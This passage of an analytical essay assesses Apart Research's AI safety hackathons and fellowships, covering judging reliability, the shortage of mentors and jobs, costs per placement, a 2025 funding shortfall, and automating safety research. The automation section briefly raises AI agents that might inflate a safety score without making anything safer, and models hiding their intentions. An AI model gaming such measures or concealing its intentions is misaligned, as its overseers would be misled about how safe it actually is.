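With only eight reports, though, the gap is very weak evidence. If you shuffled Schipper's eight presentation scores randomly, the two halves would differ by at least 0.75 about half of the time. The last four reports may also have been better written. Schipper then reread the first four and decided that two of them had been scored too harshly, which is more convincing evidence. The problem is probably real, but we can't reliably estimate its size from one judge's scores.

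Scoring errors do the most harm when a strong report scores too low, because the team may go home and never hear from the field again. A second reading of the reports just below the cut would catch some of these cases. If a weak report scores too high, Apart will find out in the longer programmes, before it has spent months on the team.

More careful reading would help someone like Alice less. Only one of the three scores concerns how much the work would matter, and a judge may not be able to tell in half an hour. Another person replying to Braun guessed that only a few dozen people can seriously evaluate ambitious proposals, and that they need a lot of time to do it. A sprint can probably find people who work quickly and explain themselves well, but it may miss people with strange ideas that might be important.

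### Students, professionals and outsiders

Wentworth wrote that "the main problem, according to me, is the EA recruiting pipeline", meaning the university clubs of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He thought these clubs bring in fairly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates, who lack the skill to make progress on the hardest problems. He would rather recruit people at about the level of a "physics postdoc". The reviewer who defended tractable work also thought Wentworth was wrong about the technical backgrounds of people at MATS, a well-known research training programme.

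When Apart Research rejected the label "undergraduate talent pipeline" in 2025, it said that most sprint participants were graduate students or older. If that is right, the label is inaccurate. But mid-career people are still a minority, at 30 to 40% by Apart's rough estimate, so its claim that they account for most of its impact depends on who stays after the weekend. The ten fellows from the METR sprint fit the claim, with six professionals and four students, but ten people from one event with a strong cybersecurity theme are too small and narrow a sample to confirm it.

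Apart also seeks physicists, biologists and economists, and Wentworth would probably approve of that. But he wants such people to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, while Apart tries to bring them into it.

Apart expects these outsiders to be most useful on neglected topics, where they may know things that safety researchers don't. In the METR sprint, for example, people from tech and cybersecurity went on to study how to test AI models for dangerous cyber abilities. Several people in the thread under Braun's post were less hopeful about outsiders in general. One doubted how often research taste, the sense of which questions are worth asking, transfers between fields. Another thought that good taste elsewhere implied very little about taste in alignment. Both views are compatible with the METR example, because outsiders can help a lot when AI safety needs expertise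 that already exists in other fields, but nobody has ready-made expertise on how to align a system more capable than its makers.

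## Whether mentors, jobs and money can keep pace

A sprint can find a promising researcher, but somebody then has to train, employ and pay that person. Many people who work on careers in AI safety think the field already has plenty of willing beginners but lacks experienced mentors, research managers, jobs and grants. If they are right, a hackathon that brings in another thousand people mostly adds to the number waiting for that support. Most of this criticism concerns training programmes in general rather than Apart.

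### Mentors and jobs

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that technical organisations mostly lacked senior people who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, even when there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore look for people who need almost no supervision, and beginners struggle to get the experience that would get them hired. Some large organisations, however, could have supervised more people but were not allowed to hire them. MATS calls its findings a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study.

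MATS's growth fits the mentor shortage less neatly. According to MATS's *Summer 2025* and *Summer 2026*, the number of mentors grew by 75% in a year, from 57 to 100, while the number of fellows grew by only 22%, from 98 to 120. Applications rose by 52%, from 1,454 to 2,210, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* Perhaps the newer mentors have less time, or share fellows with a colleague. In summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors, twice as many as took part, so willing mentors weren't scarce, though mentors who are good enough and have the time may be.

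MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, after removing duplicates, and 126 offers, a rate of 5.7%. MATS used scores from a language model to eliminate most of the others before a mentor saw them. Mentors ranked 189 of the 804 who reached the last stage, and 63 of those ended up on a waitlist. With more room, MATS might have taken those 63 too, half as many again as it made offers to. The true number could be higher, because a mentor with one place has little reason to rank twenty people.

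Other fellowships are at least as hard to get into. Pivotal Research, for example, accepts about 3% of its applicants. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) sorts the field's programmes by type of work and by how prepared applicants need to be. It puts Apart's hackathons at the lowest of four stages of preparation, alongside self-study and reading groups, because anyone can start there. Most hackathon participants who want to go further will have to compete for places in these same fellowships.

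Fellows also face a shortage of jobs when they finish. Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. McAleese counted about 1,100 FTEs in the whole field a year earlier. Even at 40% growth, the field would add only about 440 jobs in a year, or about one for every five graduates. McAleese probably missed many jobs, and some graduates will return to a degree or take a second fellowship, but graduates would still outnumber new jobs even if these estimates were well off.

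The programmes may also be training people for the wrong jobs. In 2025, only about three of the more than 20 full-time AI safety fellowships were for people who didn't want to do research. Żurek's review suggests the field is short of senior mentors, experienced operations staff, people who build up the field, and grantmakers. Someone who would run an organisation well may never enter the field, because the usual route is a research fellowship.

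Research training is still useful for research managers, because they have to understand the projects. Their role is one of the hardest in the field to fill. According to Apart Research, Philip Quirke, an IT professional with no AI experience, went through its fellowship and became a research project manager at the safety organisation FAR.AI.

Apart relies on published papers to get its fellows hired. The people MATS interviewed gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a recommendation from a researcher they trusted, which a remote fellow may find hard to get. But some of them wanted four-week work trials so that they could screen four or five times as many candidates. Apart's Studio lasts about four weeks, and an employer could use it as such a trial.

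Experienced professionals, the group Apart most wants to attract, also find it hard to enter the field. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience described it as their most complicated career change. A sprint lets people try the work for a weekend with little commitment, but it can't do much to make the career change easier.

Apart addresses the mentor shortage by having project managers support fellows, who work remotely and part-time, while partner organisations supply some of the mentoring. Hobbhahn proposes founding more organisations. Project managers can save a mentor a lot of time, but someone still has to tell a team when its question isn't worth asking. New organisations need senior people to lead them, so at first they compete for the same small group of people who could mentor.

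### From a sprint to a job

By November 2025, Apart's sprints had drawn 5,000 participants. Apart had taken on 105 fellows, about 2% of that number, and counted 30 placements, or 0.6%. A placement is a past participant's job that Apart attributes to its programmes.

At that rate, finding the 9,900 new workers needed for tenfold growth would take 1.65 million participants. Apart added about 3,700 participants in the following eleven months, and at that pace it would need about 400 years. Apart has never proposed to fill the field by itself, so it may be fairer to compare its 30 placements with the growth in McAleese's totals, which rose by about 700 FTEs between 2022 and 2025. The placements equal about 4% of that increase, which is respectable for a handful of staff.

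The 0.6% figure is probably too low. Apart admits that it kept limited data on participants at local sites, and organisers in Paris, at Georgia Tech and elsewhere have told it about several career changes. Recent participants have also had little time to find a job. Because Apart designed its pipeline so that most people would leave early, a low rate isn't a failure by its own standard.

It is harder to say how much credit Apart deserves for the 30 placements. The employers it has listed include METR and Google DeepMind, but also AIforAnimals, so some placements may fall outside AI safety. In late 2024, Apart Research reported that participants gave its hackathons an average rating of 5.7 out of 10 for their impact on the decision to pursue an AI safety career. That could mean that most participants were moderately influenced, or that half changed course and the other half had already made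 up their minds.

A comparison with similar people who didn't take part would help, but none of the 17 programmes Thomas-Walters examined, Apart included, has published one. Thomas-Walters also points out that a placement adds to the field only if the person wouldn't have got there anyway and the employer wouldn't have found someone equally good. With five graduates for every new job, the employer will often have another good candidate. The person hired may still be better than the runner-up, but that is a smaller gain than an extra worker.

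Founders create jobs for other people. Apart's former participants include Cameron Tice, who founded Geodesic Research, and Zainab Ali Majid, who founded Asymmetric Security. A few more founders like them could matter more than placing a few dozen people in existing jobs.

The later stages of the pipeline have also grown much more slowly than the sprints. The table compares Apart Research's totals from a spring 2025 appeal with its figures from November 2025 and October 2026.

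| | Spring 2025 | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint participants | 3,500+ | 5,000+ | 8,700+ |
| Studio participants | 40 | 45 | not listed |
| Fellows | 105 | 105 | 100+ |
| Placements | 26 | 30 | not listed |

The Apart Research website lists "100+" fellows, so the number may have grown a fair amount without the listing changing. If it is still close to 105, only about 1.2% of participants have become fellows. Some of the 2025 figures may also be out of date. Apart reported 22 peer-reviewed papers in both of its appeals that year, although NeurIPS had accepted more work from its teams between the two.

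In late 2024, Apart hoped to raise enough money for more than 2,000 sprint participants and over 200 fellows in 2025. It easily passed the participant target, but by November it had taken on only 105 fellows in its entire history.

### What Apart's work costs

Apart's cost figures for a single paper range from about $7,000 to $25,000, and you can get a much higher number from its budget.

| Cost per paper | Where it comes from | What it probably includes |
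|---|---|---|
| $7,266 | Late 2024 appeal | Direct costs of computing, conferences and staff support, adjusted for the chance that a team fails to publish |
| $15,000 | November 2025 appeal, assuming three fellows at $5,000 each | Support from the core team, but not the free computing that partners provide |
| $25,000 | Spring 2025 appeal, $100,000 for four papers | A larger share of salaries and overheads |
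| $64,000–95,000 | The spring 2025 budget divided by the 10 to 15 papers planned | Everything Apart does, including sprints |

All four figures could be accurate. The lowest is useful if Apart already has its staff and a donor wants to pay for one more paper. The highest figure assigns to papers the full cost of work that also produced sprints and placements, so it overstates what papers cost. The lower half of the table is relevant to a donor who wants to keep the whole organisation running.

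Apart raised about $680,000 in the year before its spring appeal and averaged ten placements a year over three years, so each placement would cost roughly $68,000 if nothing else Apart did had any value. MATS offers each fellow $43,200 in stipends and computing, and 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field. Its cost is therefore $57,600 for each alumnus who stays in the field, excluding housing and staff. The two programmes seem to have similar costs per placement, although MATS starts with people who were more likely to enter the field anyway.

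Apart argues that its costs per person fall as it grows, because its online infrastructure already exists. This is plausible for sprints. In November 2025, Apart put the cost of a sprint for 300 people at $12,500, or about $42 each, and said that it could take two to three times as many with minimal extra spending, which would bring the cost to about $14 each at 900 people. But more entries need more judges, and these figures probably leave out most of the judges' time.

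The fellowship is harder to expand cheaply because every team needs regular attention from staff. Apart wanted about $90,000 to hire another research project manager. At $5,000 per fellow, that manager would have to support 18 extra fellows a year to keep the average cost per fellow from rising. The average would fall if each manager took on more teams, but fellows would get less of the support that Apart offers to make up for scarce mentors. Apart's published figures have risen from about $3,300 in direct costs per fellow in late 2024 to $5,000 in 2025, though Apart may have changed which costs it counts.

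### The 2025 funding shortfall

In spring 2025, Apart had eight full-time staff and enough money to last until June. It asked for $954,800 to cover the next twelve months, 73% of it for staff. With $238,700 it could have continued for three months, and with $120,000 it would have had to cut staff and all its programmes.

Apart had been confident of a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, because it had done better than planned with the previous one. The fund turned it down. By Apart's account, its application was the second-highest-rated of those its contact at the fund handled, but the fund was too short of money to make such a large grant. Open Philanthropy had not withdrawn any support, but its few small grants had always been a minority of Apart's income.

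Apart found it fairly easy to raise money for specific research projects, but much harder to fund the general work of finding and training people. It depended mostly on three large funders for that work.

Apart then published a list of its mistakes. It had expanded assuming that its income would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024, and in hindsight thought it might have done better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer. It hadn't kept track of its funders' finances, had spent too little time with them in San Francisco and London, and had told the AI safety community too little about its work. Apart had outgrown its funding, and critics expect the same to happen to the whole field if it grows as fast as Apart wants.

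By November 2025, Apart was down to about four full-time staff, so the appeal presumably fell well short of its target. Apart had still run five sprints since June, including one with more than 1,000 participants, but it said it couldn't support all its qualified applicants without more money. By October 2026 it was back to eight staff, half of them in research or evaluation roles. That fits its experience that research projects are easier to fund than training.

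Some other talent programmes had much less trouble raising money. According to Thomas-Walters, Kairos, which supports university groups and runs a mentored research programme, has raised $50 million. Money for finding people exists, but a few funders decide who gets it, and one former grantmaker estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide assess AI safety grants. The shortage of money may also be temporary. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expects Anthropic donors to provide much more soon, and thinks the field will then be limited by a lack of good people and projects to fund. If so, Apart's talent search would become more valuable.

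### AI labour as an alternative to headcount

The argument so far depends on the assumption that more safety research requires more people, but a donor could also pay for AI systems to do some of the research.

Hobbhahn's *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025) argued for immediately starting to automate the safety work that people already know how to do, such as building tests for dangerous behaviour, attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and monitoring what an AI agent does. People would design the procedure, and AI would take over more of its steps as models improved. Hobbhahn was much more sceptical that the models of the time could come up with good research ideas.

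A later post, Hobbhahn's *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, gives example budgets. A team would start with $5 million, including $3 million for computing. If it could show that spending more on computing improved safety, the funder would grant it $14 million and then $108 million. From the first grant to the last, the computing budget grows 33-fold, while the budget for staff and everything else grows fourfold.

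This only works with a good measure of safety. One commenter's main concern was that AI agents might raise the score without making anything safer. Hobbhahn agreed that this could happen and said the funder should then probably stop the project.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated what share of the research tasks its agents received they completed without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that serves models.

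These results weaken Apart's case most where it relies on hackathons to produce a large volume of well-defined work. The METR sprint of 2024 got many people to build tests for AI models, which is among the first jobs Hobbhahn would automate. An organisation that needed such tests today might well give the work to agents. The case for finding people with good judgement is less affected, because someone still has to choose the problems and check the results.

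Checking agents' work can take up much of the time they save. Suppose a researcher gives agents 100 three-hour tasks and they complete 46, which saves 138 hours. The researcher doesn't know which 46 are right, so all 100 results need checking. At half an hour per result, checking takes 50 hours. At an hour and a half, it takes 150 hours, which is more than the agents saved. Checking is quick when a program can test the answer, but it could take longer than the original work when the question is whether a model is hiding its intentions.

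Hobbhahn expects researchers to spend more of their time defining projects for AI and evaluating the results. That work mostly requires experienced people, and the field already has too few of them. The organisations MATS interviewed said that senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accepted bad code without noticing. These organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. But senior researchers start out as juniors, so a field that stops training beginners could later have too few people to check its AI agents, unless AI can by then do the checking reliably.

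AI labour is expensive too. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. In its 2025 appeal, Apart budgeted $86,400 per staff member. Giving all 1,100 people in McAleese's count as much AI as the OpenAI researcher would cost $660 million a year. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models, and many safety researchers would need far less AI. Still, a field ten times larger would now need a big computing budget on top of salaries, and a donor with a fixed sum may do more good by buying more computing power for existing researchers than by funding new ones.
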